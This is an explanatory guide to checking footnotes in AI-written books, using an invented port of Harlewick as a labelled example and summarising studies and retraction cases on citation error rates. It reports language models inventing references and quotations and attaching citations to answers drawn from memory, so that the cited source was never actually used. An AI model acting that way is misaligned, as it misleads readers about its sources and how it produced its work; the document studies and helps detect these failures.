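# Checking the Footnotes of an AI-Written Book: Spot-Checks, Full Source Audits and What They Cost

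## What can be wrong with a footnote in an AI-written book?

A footnote in a work of non-fiction gives the source for a statement, so that a reader who doubts it can look up the evidence. A language model, the kind of AI system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, can write a book with several hundred footnotes in far less time than a person would need to read the works cited. The footnotes will have the usual form whether or not the model had access to any of those works, so the author who used the model, an editor or a reader has to check them separately.

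An author who adds a footnote promises that the work exists, that the details in the note are enough for a reader to find it and the relevant place in it, and that the passage there supports the statement. One of these promises can hold while another fails. The statement may also be true even though the cited work is invented, and *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) counts an invented citation as a failure even if the claim is true. Since one note may list several works, it is best to count claim-source pairs, each made up of one statement and one source that the author cites for it.

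### The kinds of failure

This example uses an invented book, a history of trade in the fictional port of Harlewick written by a language model. All its numbers are illustrative. The book has 600 footnotes, each citing one source for one statement, which makes 600 claim-source pairs. In 240 of these pairs the source is unreachable, meaning that the checker cannot read it in full because of price, location, language or loss. Here, the reason is price, since nobody can read these sources for free.

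Suppose the text claims that Harlewick doubled its salt tax in 1674, and the note reads: Ingrid Vossler, *Salt and Herring* (Hallam Press, 1987), p. 212. Author and work are as fictional as the town. The note could fail in any of these ways:

| Failure | What the checker finds | Check that exposes it |
|---|---|---|
| Fabricated reference | No catalogue lists *Salt and Herring*, and no historian called Ingrid Vossler has written on the subject | Existence check |
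| Real work, wrong details | Vossler wrote the book, but a different press published it in 1991 | Existence check |
| Real work, wrong page | Page 212 deals with shipbuilding; the salt tax comes up on page 121 | Support check |
| Unsupported citation | Page 212 describes a proposal to double the tax, which the town council rejected | Support check |
| Invented quotation | The text has Vossler calling the tax "the ruin of the small curers"; she never wrote or said so | Support check |
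| Genuine quotation, wrong work | Vossler did use those words, but in a radio interview | Support check |
| Accurate citation of an unreliable source | Page 212 does report the doubling, on the strength of a chronicle that later historians exposed as a forgery | Neither |

An existence check confirms whether there is a work with the author, title, year, and publisher or journal given in the footnote. A support check involves reading the cited passage to see whether it contains what the book claims. Medical studies call an unsupported citation a quotation error, even where there are no quotation marks. *Verification & Citation*, a guide to language models for historians, warns that a model may cite a real article by a real scholar and misrepresent its argument, so checking that the work exists is necessary but not enough.

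The last row of the table requires judging the source itself. Unreliable sources existed before AI, but AI adds to them. *From Fluent to Verifiable* (Rasheed, Banerjee and colleagues, 2026) points to machine-made junk papers in Google Scholar, which a person or a program can cite accurately.

### Notes written from memory

When a model generates a note without looking anything up, it relies only on its parameters, the billions of numbers, set during training, that determine its output. It generates a reference as it does any other text, piece by piece, with each piece a likely continuation of what precedes it, because its parameters contain no catalogue to consult. *Hierarchical Memorization in Large Language Models* (Niimi, 2025) gives a typical example. When asked for papers on a marketing technique, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 returned a nonexistent article with author names from one real study,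 the start of a title from another and the journal of a third.

How closely a reference pieced together by an AI matches a real work depends largely on how often that work's details appeared in the training text. Niimi had GPT-4.1 produce 100 references in computer science and looked each one up by hand. Fifteen were right in every detail, 68 matched a real paper but contained an error, and 17 matched nothing. Among the partly wrong ones, titles and first authors became accurate at fairly low citation counts. Co-authors and journal names began to improve only at around a thousand citations, and volume and page numbers remained erratic even for famous papers. Niimi's explanation is that people mention a well-known paper by author and title in many places but give volume and pages only in reference lists. If so, the page number is probably the part of a footnote most likely to be wrong, because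 the exact page for a particular statement appears in even fewer texts. Niimi did not test footnotes that cite a page for a particular statement.

The year of publication was no more accurate for famous papers than for obscure ones. Niimi infers from this that the model picks a year typical of the field. The prompt, which specified recent papers and used 2023 as the sample year, may be part of the reason, since the four faulty records that Niimi sets beside the correct ones are all dated 2023. In one of the four, GPT-4.1 merged two papers by the computer scientist Ian Goodfellow with nearly the same title and added a subtitle that belongs to neither. A model could presumably attribute a genuine quotation to the wrong work by the same author in the same way.

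*Predictable Confabulations* (Smith, Shock and colleagues, 2026) found a similar pattern across 38 models, 24 topics and some 8,900 references. Recall improved with the size of the model and the amount of scholarly literature on the topic. The smallest models produced little more than templates; one gave nine references for political science, eight of which were the same book, Robert Dahl's *Polyarchy*, under different years. Mid-sized models cited real works with corrupted details. The largest model scored 0.90 out of 1 on climate change but 0.43 on preventing school dropout in rural areas, a topic with only 32 works in the study's database. A minor port's history would be much closer to rural school dropout than to climate change in the amount written about it. Smith co-founded the service that graded the references, but the other four authors tested it against human raters and found that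 it never certified a fabricated reference as real.

Studies disagree on whether most false references are pure inventions or damaged copies of real ones. Naser (2026), in *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters*, compared the references of ten commercial models with three databases and found that only 6% of those that failed to match bore no resemblance to any indexed work. Ansari (2026), in *Compound Deception in Elite Peer Review*, classified 100 fabricated citations from papers accepted at NeurIPS 2025, a large AI conference, and judged 66 of them to be complete inventions. Much of the gap comes from how the two samples were selected. Naser counted a reference as false if it fell below a strict similarity score, but a follow-up web search found that 71 of 75 references just below that score were real works. Ansari started with citations that GPTZero, a detection company, had already failed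 to find. A similarity score also cannot distinguish a garbled version of a real work from a chance resemblance to an unrelated one, as Smith and colleagues note.

A person who could not remember a reference might leave a gap, but Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that training and testing reward a model for guessing plausibly rather than admitting uncertainty. Whether the prompt asks for references also matters. In Naser's experiment, the models gave no formal references in 3,030 answers to prompts that did not ask for them. Someone who requests a fully annotated book is asking for hundreds, including on points that the training text barely covered.

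### Notes written after a search

Many current AI systems search before they write. A deep research agent, for example, searches the web in many steps and writes a report with citations. Search makes invented works less likely, because the model can copy the author and title from a page it has retrieved. The typical failure is then a citation to a real source that doesn't support the statement. *Cited but Not Verified* (Onweller, Lumer and colleagues, 2026) scored 14 models separately on whether their links worked, whether the linked pages were relevant, and whether those pages supported the statement. The pages were relevant far more often than they supported the statement.

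Some of this comes from the way search works. Rasheed and colleagues explain that retrieval systems rank texts by similarity to the claim, so a search for evidence that a treatment reduces a symptom returns papers that mention both, including ones that refute the effect. In the Harlewick case, a passage about the council's rejection of the higher salt tax would closely match the claim that the council doubled the tax.

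The model may also produce the statement first and attach a source afterwards, which researchers call post-rationalisation. *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (2024) gives the example of a model that names Berlin as the capital of Germany without using any document, then cites one that merely contains the word "Berlin". In *Cited but Unused*, Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026) tested for this by taking a fact, usually a date, that appeared in both the model's answer and the retrieved passages, replacing it in the passages with a false one, and asking the question again. A model that still gave the original date must have drawn it from memory. Depending on the model, this happened in 1.2% to 15.7% of the cases they could classify. The four largest models attached a citation to between 89% and 100% of these answers, about as often as to answers that did come from the passages.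 All the models were small by current standards, and the rate rose when the false date was further from the true one, so the percentages are not a reliable guide to the systems people use for books. In *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, Khan and Bhuyan (2026) estimated that roughly one citation in seven was post-rationalised on questions based on Wikipedia, and found that training which rewarded correct answers did not reduce this share.

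A post-rationalised note can still pass a support check, because the cited page may happen to agree with the statement. The reader would then find nothing wrong with the note, but this doesn't show that the system used the source.

Longer pipelines add errors as information passes between components. In a deep research agent, one component typically searches, another takes notes and a third assembles the report. *Who is the Agent to Blame?* (Hirsch, Wan and colleagues, 2026) compares this to a game of telephone. In Nvidia's AI-Q system, the search component made mistakes in about 4% of the extracts it copied from single documents and in 62% of the sentences summarising several documents. An AI judge identified these mistakes, and it agreed with human annotators on 76% of 50 test sentences, so the exact figures are uncertain, but the gap between copying and summarising is very wide. In such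 a summary, a statement from one source can end up with another source's citation, or with none.

An AI system with a search tool may write some notes in a chapter from memory and others from search results, and a reader usually cannot tell which are which.

### Why the failures read as smoothly as the sound notes

The same process generates good notes and bad ones, in the same format and confident tone. Naser calls false references nearly indistinguishable from legitimate ones unless somebody looks them up. On average, false references had fewer authors and more recent publication years, and a classifier that used only the text of the reference could rank a false one as more suspect than a real one in about 88% of pairs. That may help an editor decide which notes to check first, but it can't establish whether an individual note is false.

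Ansari found more than one fault in every one of the 100 NeurIPS citations, and some combinations of faults make a false note more convincing. For example, an invented title may come with a working link to a different, genuine paper, and a reader who clicks on it sees a real article and moves on. Three to five reviewers had read each of the papers containing these citations, but they may not have opened the references. One of the fabricated works had already appeared in the reference list of an earlier preprint. Ansari suspects that a model reproduced the error from its training data, but a person copying the entry would have produced the same error. Finding a reference in another bibliography therefore does not prove that the work exists.

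Exact words in quotation marks used to suggest that a source existed and that someone had read it. An author who quoted a source had normally had the page open, or had copied from somebody who had, and the likely errors were a dropped word or a wrong page number. A language model generates the words inside the marks in the same way as the words around them, so it may reproduce a famous line exactly or invent one that suits the speaker and the argument. 404 Media's *Ars Technica Pulls Article With AI Fabricated Quotes About AI Generated Article* reports that Ars Technica, a technology publication, retracted an article in which an AI tool had attributed invented words to a source. A quotation can also be half genuine. The Miami Herald's *Book on Truth in the Age of AI Contains Quotes Made Up*, a reprint of a New York Times report, describes one such quotation, attributed to the philosopher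 Lee McIntyre in the 2026 book *The Future of Truth*. A checker therefore has to find the whole quotation in the cited work, not just its opening words. An author who prints such quotations may have acted in good faith and never seen the source.

### Spot-check and full source audit

In a spot-check, the checker tests some of the footnotes to estimate how often footnotes fail across the whole book. In a full source audit, the checker opens every cited source and compares it with the statement the book cites it for, to find out which footnotes fail.

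Suppose a checker draws 60 of the 600 Harlewick notes at random, obtains every source and finds that 6 notes fail the support check. The error rate, meaning the share of claim-source pairs that fail a stated check, is 10% in the sample, so the whole book probably contains about 60 bad notes. That estimate may be all a reader needs to decide how far to trust the book. An author or editor who wants to correct the book needs to find every bad note, and the sample identifies only six of them, leaving about 54 unknown.

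According to *Verification & Citation*, checking a representative sample is enough for routine summaries, but anything a historian will publish or teach from needs a check of every claim and citation. For the Harlewick book, that means checking all 600 notes, including the 240 whose sources the checker cannot open without paying.

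## How often do the footnotes fail?

Nobody appears to have published a large audit of complete AI-written books, so any estimate of how many footnotes in such a book will fail has to rely on narrower evidence: a few books that journalists or publishers examined after a complaint, tests of AI-written reports, automated scans of millions of scientific papers, and studies of how often human authors misreport their sources. The rates range from about one reference in 24,000 to more than nine in ten. They vary partly because the studies counted different failures, such as a work that does not exist, a web address that does not open, or a page that does not support the statement. A book can have many of one and few of another. The samples also differ, because people chose most of the references in scientific papers, while tests of AI systems look only at references that a model produced.

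### Books

*Mastering Machine Learning: From Basics to Advanced*, a 257-page textbook that Springer Nature published in April 2025, has 46 references. A researcher wrote to Retraction Watch, a news site that covers withdrawn research, after finding that the book cited him for works that do not exist. The site's *Springer Nature book on machine learning is full of made-up citations* (2025) reports that two-thirds of the 18 references checked either did not exist or had substantial errors.

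The second category covers errors that a quick search for the title would miss. The book cited a paper that the computer scientist Yehuda Dar had co-written, but placed it in *IEEE Signal Processing Magazine* when it had appeared only as a preprint. The book also cited the textbook *Deep Learning* correctly, but referred to a section that doesn't seem to exist. Aaron Courville, a co-author of the textbook, said the section was certainly not on pages 194–201.

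Springer Nature then investigated and retracted the book. According to Retraction Watch's *Springer Nature retracts book with fake citations* (2025), the publisher could not verify the source of 25 of the 46 references (54%), including 12 that Retraction Watch had already reported. The failure rate was therefore 12 in 18 among the references that Retraction Watch checked and 13 in 28 among the rest. Retraction Watch did not explain how it chose its 18. It may have started with the ones that looked suspicious, but chance could also explain the difference. The share of bad references in the book could be higher than 54%, because some of the other 21 may cite real works that do not support the text.

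*Publisher under fire after 'fake' citations found in AI ethics guide* (The Times, 2025) examined another Springer Nature book, *Social, Ethical and Legal Aspects of Generative AI*, whose chapters have different authors. For the article, Guillaume Cabanac, a computer scientist at the University of Toulouse, ran two chapters through BibCheck, a program that looks for fabricated references. At least 11 of 21 references in the first chapter matched no known paper, and 8 of 11 in the fourth were untraceable. One reference was to the "Harvard AI Journal", which does not exist. Six other chapters appeared to be accurate, so a reader who checked only one of those would have concluded that the book was sound.

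Neither book is a confirmed case of AI writing. When Retraction Watch asked whether a language model had been used to write *Mastering Machine Learning*, its author did not answer. In both cases, the evidence of AI use is the references themselves. Both books drew attention because their references were so bad, so they show how high the failure rate can go in a book from a major academic publisher, but we can infer little from them about the typical book.

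Springer Nature's own figures do not show how common such books are. Retraction Watch's *Springer Nature to start issuing expressions of concern for books* (2026) reports 124 investigations of books in 2022 and 210 in 2025, when the company published about 14,500 books. The investigations cover plagiarism, unverified authorship and image problems as well as AI, and a book can come under investigation years after publication. In October 2025 Michał Wójcik, a research integrity specialist, wrote a short program that identified several more books with non-existent citations. Publishers have had little chance of catching these before publication, because reviewers have usually read only the proposal and one chapter.

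The known failures in *The Future of Truth*, the 2026 book with the half-genuine McIntyre quotation, are quotations. Its author, Steven Rosenbaum, used ChatGPT and Claude for research, writing and editing, but maintains that he wrote the book himself. The New York Times, in a report reprinted by the Miami Herald, counted more than half a dozen false or misattributed quotations in the sections it reviewed. The technology journalist Kara Swisher denied saying the words attributed to her. The psychologist Lisa Feldman Barrett said that two quotations attributed to one of her books did not appear in it and were also wrong. Meredith Broussard did make the remark attributed to her, but in a 2023 radio interview, not in the book that Rosenbaum cited.

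Nearly five months later, Rosenbaum (2026), in *I wrote The Future of Truth*, put the number of quotations that did not hold up at 26. The newspaper had looked at only some sections, so its lower count is unsurprising. Calculating the rate of false quotations would require the total number of quotations in the book. Rosenbaum gives only the number of citations, more than 400. Dividing 26 by that number gives about 6%, but many citations support paraphrased statements, and words from the author's own interviews may carry no citation at all. The 400 citations are also those in the book as it stands today, after he had begun correcting it.

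Rosenbaum has explained how the errors survived, though this is only his account. Early on, he writes, the AI systems produced dead web addresses, false article identifiers and quotations without a source, which were easy to spot. Later, during editing, AI "fixed" some quotations, and the altered ones read cleanly. The book went through five editorial rounds with more than 4,000 tracked changes. If he is right, editing removes the errors visible on the page and leaves those that can be found only by opening the source. An edited book may then contain few invented works but still have many false quotations or unsupported citations.

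### Reports by AI research agents

Tests of deep research agents measure the failure rate before any human editing. The most direct evidence comes from Onweller and colleagues at the consultancy PwC. They gave 14 models a web search tool and had them write reports answering research questions from a pool of 130. A program then paired each sentence with the link the model had given for it, and an AI judge scored the linked page for relevance and support. Each scored unit is therefore very close to a claim-source pair.

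For the 11 models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, 94% to 100% of the links worked, 81% to 96% of the pages were on topic, and 39% to 77% supported the sentence that cited them. Claude Opus 4.5 did best on support and GPT-5 Mini worst. GPT-5.4 had one broken link in 2,159, but only 48% of its citations supported the sentence. A reader who clicked its links and glanced at each page would have found almost nothing wrong. The three open-source models scored between 24% and 51% on support, and on most questions they failed to produce a report with valid citations.

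These figures probably overstate how often a careful human checker would reject a note. The judge had to give a zero if the page contradicted the sentence, if the page did not contain the information, or if the judge was uncertain. A human checker would also fail a note for the first two reasons, but could read further when uncertain. For the topic test, the program cut each page to its first 5,000 characters, which is less than three pages of a typical book. The paper does not state whether the support test used the same cut. If it did, any statement supported only by a later passage would have counted as unsupported. The program also assigned a link at the end of a passage to all the preceding sentences that had no link of their own, and the model may have meant some of those as its own comment. Onweller and colleagues calibrated the judge by reviewing 50 to 100 of its decisions by hand,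 but the main text gives no rate of agreement. An AI judge can also make the opposite error and accept a page that merely sounds right.

The newest models in the test are GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, and later models could do better or worse. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 54% on support, well below its predecessor's 77%, and GPT-5.4 scored below GPT-5.2. Models that produced more citations also tended to be less accurate, so a new model that writes longer reports with more citations could well do worse on this measure.

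In a separate experiment, Onweller and colleagues limited how many tool calls two of the models could make. A tool call is one use of a tool such as web search. They tested seven limits between 2 and 150. The table gives the share of citations that passed the support test.

| Maximum tool calls | GPT-5.4 | Claude Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 79% | 80% |
| 10 | 46% | 74% |
| 30 | 43% | 69% |
| 50 | 38% | 61% |
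| 70 | 36% | 62% |
| 100 | 37% | 59% |
| 150 | 17% | 58% |

The share of working links and relevant pages stayed above 92% throughout. Onweller and colleagues conclude that the models still find suitable pages but increasingly mix up which fact came from which page. Another possible explanation is that a model with dozens of pages combines several of them in one sentence, so no single page fully supports it, whereas a model with only two searches writes simple sentences that each follow one page. Hirsch and colleagues found that AI-Q made far more mistakes when it summarised several documents than when it copied from one, which would fit either explanation. The paper does not give the number of citations behind each percentage, so the exact values are less certain than the downward trend. GPT-5.4's last figure in particular looks odd, because its score had barely changed for a long stretch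 before it.

An author who wants a book with hundreds of notes will presumably let the agent search a lot. If the results carry over, such a book would fall towards the lower end of the table, unless the agent researches and writes each short passage separately.

Web addresses that fail are less common than sources that don't support the claims citing them, but they are not rare. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* tested the links that ten models and agents had produced in answer to research questions. Between 5% and 18% did not open. The researchers classed these as invented if the Wayback Machine, a public archive of web pages, had never stored a copy. Between 3% and 13% of all links fell into this group. The paper presents this as a conservative estimate, partly because it left out pages that block automated visitors. But the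 archive is incomplete, so a dead link to a real page that was never archived would also have counted as invented. An invented address also doesn't always mean a fabricated reference, since the work may exist at a different address.

The two deep research agents in the study together invented 10.7% of their addresses, compared with 4.8% for the eight models that ran a simpler search. Most of that gap comes from Google's agent, which invented 13.3%. OpenAI's agent invented 3.5%, and about two-thirds of its dead links had once led to a real page. In a second set of 168,021 links, from three other models, the share that did not open varied by subject, from 5.4% in business to 11.4% in theology, with classical studies also near the top. The researchers associate the higher rates with specialised or fast-changing web content, so a book on the history of a small port might fall in the upper part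 of the range.

Dead links are also the easiest failure to remove. When the researchers gave three models a tool that tests whether a link opens, the share of dead links in the models' final answers fell below 1%. A book cleaned up this way would do much better on any check of whether its links open, but the linked pages would support the text no better than before.

### Published papers

Automated scans of scientific papers cover far more references than any test of AI systems, but they count only references to works that do not exist. CIDRAP's *Review uncovers rising rate of fake references in published biomedical papers* (2026) reports on a study in The Lancet by Maxim Topaz and colleagues at Columbia University. They scanned 2.5 million papers in PubMed Central, a free archive of biomedical research, and found 4,046 fabricated references among the 97.1 million they could verify, or about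 one in 24,000. They estimate that 91% of the references their system flagged were fabricated.

The rate has risen steeply. One paper in 2,828 had at least one fabricated reference in 2023, compared with one in 458 in 2025 and one in 277 in the first seven weeks of 2026. About 91% of the affected papers had only one or two fabricated references. A few were more like *Mastering Machine Learning*. In a 2025 paper on a technique in urological surgery, 60% of the 30 references checked were made up, and each fake was tailored to the topic and attributed to real urologists. Topaz and colleagues say paper mills, which sell fraudulent manuscripts, may also have contributed to the increase.

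A larger estimate comes from Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM hallucinations in the wild*. They searched large academic databases, and then Google Scholar, for the titles of 111 million references from papers on three preprint servers and in PubMed Central. Some genuine references fail such a search because the title contains a mistake or no database lists the work. The researchers therefore used the level of unmatched titles from before language models came into wide use as a baseline and attributed the increase since then to AI, without calling any individual reference false.

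By August 2025 the excess had reached 0.21% of references on bioRxiv (biology), 0.27% in PubMed Central, 0.39% on arXiv (mathematics, physics and computer science) and 1.91% on SSRN (working papers in the social sciences, law and the humanities). If the trend held to the end of the year, the four collections would have gained nearly 147,000 non-existent references in 2025. The SSRN figure is the most relevant to a history book.

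The two studies' estimates for PubMed Central differ considerably. The Lancet team counted 51.3 fabricated references per 10,000 papers at the end of 2025. With about 39 verified references per paper, that is roughly 0.013% of references, a twentieth of Zhao and colleagues' estimate for August. The methods explain at least part of the difference. As CIDRAP describes it, the Lancet scan looked up each reference's identifier, such as a PubMed number, and compared the record with the details in the paper, so it probably missed fabricated references that had no identifier. Zhao and colleagues' method does not need an identifier, but it would attribute to AI any other change since 2022 that made titles harder to match, such as more citations of works not yet in the databases. The true rate probably lies between the two estimates.

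Even the higher estimate means that more than 98% of references in these collections point to real works. This is weak evidence about a book written entirely by a model, where every reference comes from the model, because most of the papers in the scans had human authors who chose most of their references themselves. Zhao and colleagues found that the number of papers with a few unmatched references grew much faster than the number with at least half unmatched. They suggest that authors are taking some references from a language model without fully checking them.

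Zhao and colleagues cite experiments from 2023 to 2025 in which between 19.9% and 91.4% of references taken straight from a model were hallucinated, depending on the model and the date. They regard these rates as an upper bound on what reaches readers, since an author might notice some of the errors. Later checks seem to remove few of the errors that authors miss. Zhao and colleagues checked the published versions of 2,241 bioRxiv preprints that had unmatched references, and 85.3% of the hallucinated references were still there.

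### Errors by human authors

Human authors also cite sources that do not support what they write, so an AI-written book with some unsupported citations is not necessarily worse than a conventional one. The best measurements come from medicine. *Systematic review and meta-analysis of quotation inaccuracy in medicine* (Baethge and Jergas, 2025) combined 46 studies that compared statements in medical texts with their cited sources. Of about 32,000 citations, 16.9% were wrong in some way, and 8.0% were major errors, meaning the source did not support the claim at all. The citations date from 1984 to 2022, and ChatGPT appeared only in late 2022, so these are almost entirely human errors. The error rate did not improve over that period.

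Minor errors are often very small. In one study, an article referred to 42 patients where its source had described 42 abscesses in 40 patients. The total also includes secondary citations, where an author cites a review article for a finding that the review took from another source. These made up 5.3% of citations in the studies that reported them. A support check of the kind described here would pass most of them because the cited page does contain the statement, and so would Onweller and colleagues' judge. The human error rate most comparable to the AI results is therefore probably a little below 17%.

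Error rates vary so much between studies that the average is a poor guide to any single text. Baethge and Jergas calculate that a new study of the same kind could be expected to find a total error rate anywhere between 5% and 46%. Researchers also have to judge whether a discrepancy is serious enough to count. Seven studies measured how well two raters agreed, and agreement was good overall. But it was low in the one study covered by *Quotation accuracy in medical journal articles* (Jergas and Baethge, 2015) that reported agreement separately for minor errors.

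That earlier analysis found a total error rate of 25.4%. The 2025 figure is lower mainly because it was counted differently, so it doesn't show that authors have become more careful. If an article cites the same work three times and misrepresents it once, the error rate is one in one when counted by works, but one in three when counted by claim-source pairs. The 2015 analysis divided mostly by the number of works. For 2025, Baethge and Jergas divided by the number of statements, and where a study had not reported that number, they estimated it from the average of 1.56 statements per work. The same method gives 17.0% for the 28 studies in the 2015 analysis. The 24 studies in the new analysis that needed no such estimate averaged 21.5%, so the 2025 figure may be somewhat low.

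The methods of these studies tend to exclude fabricated references. Jergas and Baethge, for example, left out of their 2015 count any reference too faulty to trace. The 17% therefore applies to works that a checker could find and read. It also comes from medical texts, mostly peer-reviewed research articles, and may not hold for history books.

### What to expect in an AI-written book

The table gives rough ranges, based on this evidence, for the failure rate in a book whose notes nobody has checked. The ranges differ between notes written from memory and notes written after a search.

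| Failure | Notes written from memory | Notes written after a search | Human authors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fabricated reference | About 15% to 90% | About 3% to 13%, judging by invented web addresses | Close to 0% |
| Real work, wrong details | About two-thirds in one small test | No usable figure | Not part of the studies above |
| Unsupported citation | No usable figure | About 20% to 60% | About 17%, with single studies likely to fall between 5% and 46% |
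| Invented or misattributed quotation | No usable figure | No usable figure | No usable figure |

When a model writes references from memory, the share it fabricates ranges from a little below the 17% that Niimi found for GPT-4.1 to the highest rate in the experiments that Zhao and colleagues cite. Smith and colleagues found that the largest models can do better than this on subjects with a big literature, while a book on an obscure subject belongs in the upper part of the range. *Mastering Machine Learning*, with 54% of its references untraceable, falls in the middle. If the author has looked up every work and removed those that do not exist, the rate should drop below 2%, the level of published papers.

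Among models from the large companies that searched before citing, the share of unsupported citations ranged from 23% for the best to 61% for the worst. The range in the table begins slightly lower because the AI judge counted uncertain cases as failures. That range overlaps with the one for human authors, so a good system on a suitable subject may cite about as accurately as a weak medical article. In the middle of the range, though, AI notes fail more than twice as often as the human average. No study here measured how often sources support notes written from memory, but there is little reason to expect better results than after a search, since the model had no page in front of it.

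Suppose a deep research agent wrote the Harlewick book. Between 18 and 78 of its 600 notes would cite works that do not exist, and between 120 and 360 would fail a support check. Notes that cite nonexistent works also fail the support check, so adding the two numbers would count those notes twice. At the human average, about 100 notes would fail the support check.

The evidence doesn't justify a percentage for false quotations. The only count here is the 26 in *The Future of Truth*, one book, which a human author wrote with AI assistance and editors had gone over five times. An editor can't assume that false quotations are rare in a book that involved AI, and would do better to look up every quotation.

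## How is a single footnote checked?

The checker first runs quick searches to see whether the cited work exists. If it does, the checker obtains the source and reads the passage, which usually takes much longer. Jung, Yoo and colleagues (2026), in *Citation integrity in the AI era*, recommend this order to medical journals as part of a procedure they have not tested. The procedure has three layers: whether the work exists, whether the note gives its details correctly, and whether it supports the statement. They think software can do much of the work in the first two layers, but a person has to decide the third.

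This example again uses the invented Harlewick book, with illustrative numbers. According to the text, the town council doubled the salt tax in 1674, from two pence to four pence a bushel. The footnote cites Ingrid Vossler, *Salt and Herring* (Hallam Press, 1987), p. 212.

### Splitting the note into pairs

The checker first writes down which statement belongs to which source. This is easy in the Harlewick book, where each note cites one source for one statement. Suppose another book says that a fire destroyed a port's warehouses in 1702 and that the merchants then moved to the northern quay, and the note lists two works. Two statements and two works make four possible pairs, but the author may have used one work for the fire and the other for the move. For this reason, the researchers who judged AI-written reports in *Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation* (2026) answered separately whether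 the cited sources fully supported a claim and whether each source supported it. A checker can drop the pairs that the author evidently did not intend, as long as every statement keeps at least one source and every source keeps at least one statement.

Long sentences are easier to check in pieces. In *Teaching the Atomic Sentence Method for Source-Verified, AI-Assisted Literature Synthesis*, Liu, Chu and colleagues (2026) taught hospital staff to break their sources into units of at most 25 words that make sense on their own, and to compare each unit with the original PDF. They did not test whether this makes citations more accurate. A checker should not split too finely, though, because that would lower the book's error rate without any change in the book. If the year, the amount and the council's role each became a separate pair, one faulty note would count as three passes and one failure.

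When a note comes at the end of a paragraph, the reader can't tell which of the preceding sentences it covers. The program of Onweller and colleagues applied such notes to every preceding sentence without a note, which also takes in the writer's own comments. Applying them only to the last sentence would leave most of the paragraph unchecked. A reasonable compromise is to go back to the previous note or the start of the paragraph and check each sentence that reports a fact, leaving out comments and transitions.

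In journal articles, it is usually clear which text a citation covers. For *Assessing citation integrity in biomedical publications*, Sarol, Ming and colleagues (2024) had students mark the text that each citation covered. The students agreed almost perfectly, because it was usually just the sentence containing the citation. Baethge and Jergas advise authors to put each reference directly next to the claim it supports. Checking footnotes misses factual sentences that no note covers, and Baethge and Jergas found no study that had counted missing citations.

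### Does the work exist?

For a book, the checker searches for the exact title in a large library catalogue. For an article, the checker starts with Crossref, a registry in which publishers record the details of their publications. If the exact title returns nothing, searching for a few distinctive words from it, or for the author's name with the subject, may still turn up a work whose title is garbled in the note.

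*Against Moral Panic and Citation Fiction*, a critique of a medical article, shows how to continue when these searches fail. The critic, who judged references in the article to be invented, searched Google Scholar, Google, PubMed and Crossref, then the journal's website, and finally looked up what the journal had printed on the cited pages of the cited volume. This last step gives the strongest evidence, because the reference can't be right as it stands if a different article is on those pages. For a book, the closest equivalents are the publisher's list for that year and a list of the author's works.

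A work can appear in search results even if it does not exist. Information Matters, a website about information research, explains that scholarly search engines also collect references from other papers, so they can list a work simply because someone has cited it. Tay (2025), in *Why Ghost References Still Haunt Us in 2025*, describes a Google Scholar entry for a nonexistent work with 43 citations. Its supposed authors had published on similar topics, which made it more believable. One of them appears to be Ben Williamson of the University of Edinburgh. In the university's *AI is Inventing Academic Articles* (2026), he describes finding repeated citations of a "phantom article" under his name. A search result should count only if it leads to the text itself, to its publisher or to a library that holds a copy.

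A failed search doesn't prove that a work is invented. Jung and colleagues warn that automated tools cover books, websites and reports incompletely, and recommend a manual search whenever a tool finds nothing. *Severity Stratification Changes What Hallucination Rates Mean*, an audit of AI answers in orthodontics, separated references that no database returned from those where the query itself had failed, and called neither group fabricated. By contrast, *Performance of 5 Large Language Models in Perioperative Consultation for Pediatric Hypospadias*, a test of AI advice on children's surgery, classed every article its reviewers could not retrieve as fabricated. That rule would be too harsh for a local history, which may cite pamphlets that no database lists.

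Once the checker finds the work, they compare its author, title, publisher or journal, year, volume and pages with the note. If the note has an identifier, the checker follows it and checks that it leads to the same work. For an article, this is usually a DOI, a permanent code that opens the publication's page. A working DOI may still be the wrong one. Data School's *How we investigated ghost references in academic articles* (2026) describes a scan of 136,471 articles that tested whether each DOI existed but not whether it matched the rest of the reference. Such a scan would pass an invented title with another paper's DOI.

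In the example, a national library lists *Salt and Herring* with the author, press and year that the note gives. The book has 340 pages, so it has a page 212. The note passes the existence check, but the catalogue record doesn't show whether Vossler wrote anything about a salt tax.

### Reading the passage

The checker opens page 212, if possible in the edition the note cites, since page numbers often change between editions. If the page deals with something else, the checker tries the neighbouring pages, the index and a full-text search. This is especially worthwhile for notes that a model wrote from memory, because their page numbers are unreliable. It also helps to search for synonyms, since a historian may call the tax a duty, a toll or an excise.

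Full-text search can miss words in tables, captions and poor scans. Sarol and colleagues excluded evidence in tables and figures from their study, although they say it is fairly common. Their students often chose different sentences as evidence for the same citation, because several sentences in an article could be relevant. The checker should therefore copy out the sentence they based the verdict on, with its page number, so that someone else can see the evidence.

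The next step is to compare the passage with the statement point by point:

| Point | The book's text | Page 212 | Match? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who | The town council | The town council | Yes |
| What | Doubled the salt tax | Rejected a proposal to double it | No |
| When | 1674 | 1674 | Yes |
| How much | From two pence to four pence | From two pence to four pence | Yes |
| How certain | Stated as fact | Stated as fact | Yes |

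The footnote fails the check because the council never doubled the tax. The other four points match, so a reader who skimmed the page for the year and the amounts would pass it.

Any of the other points can also fail. Mogull (2017), in *Accuracy of cited "facts" in medical research articles*, gives an example where the "who" was wrong. An article stated that the lead levels in its human subjects were below those usually associated with kidney failure, and cited a study of rats. In those rats, kidney failure had persisted after the lead levels returned to normal. In another of his examples, an article reported no association between vitamin A in the blood and later cancer, but the cited study had looked only at breast cancer.

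Vague amounts are also hard to check. *NewsBench* (2026), a test of AI news reporting, mentions a claim that "most states" openly see a legitimacy problem in the structure of the UN Security Council. Experts could reasonably disagree on whether the evidence was enough for "most". Certainty needs checking too, because a source may say that something probably happened while the book says it did.

The checker judges only whether the source supports the statement, not whether the statement is true. Under the guidelines in *VetScore* (2026), a study of AI answers to veterinary questions, a true claim fails if the cited text does not support it, and a claim passes if the text supports it, even when the judge suspects that the text is wrong. If the checker knew from another book that Harlewick did double the tax in 1674, the note to Vossler would still fail.

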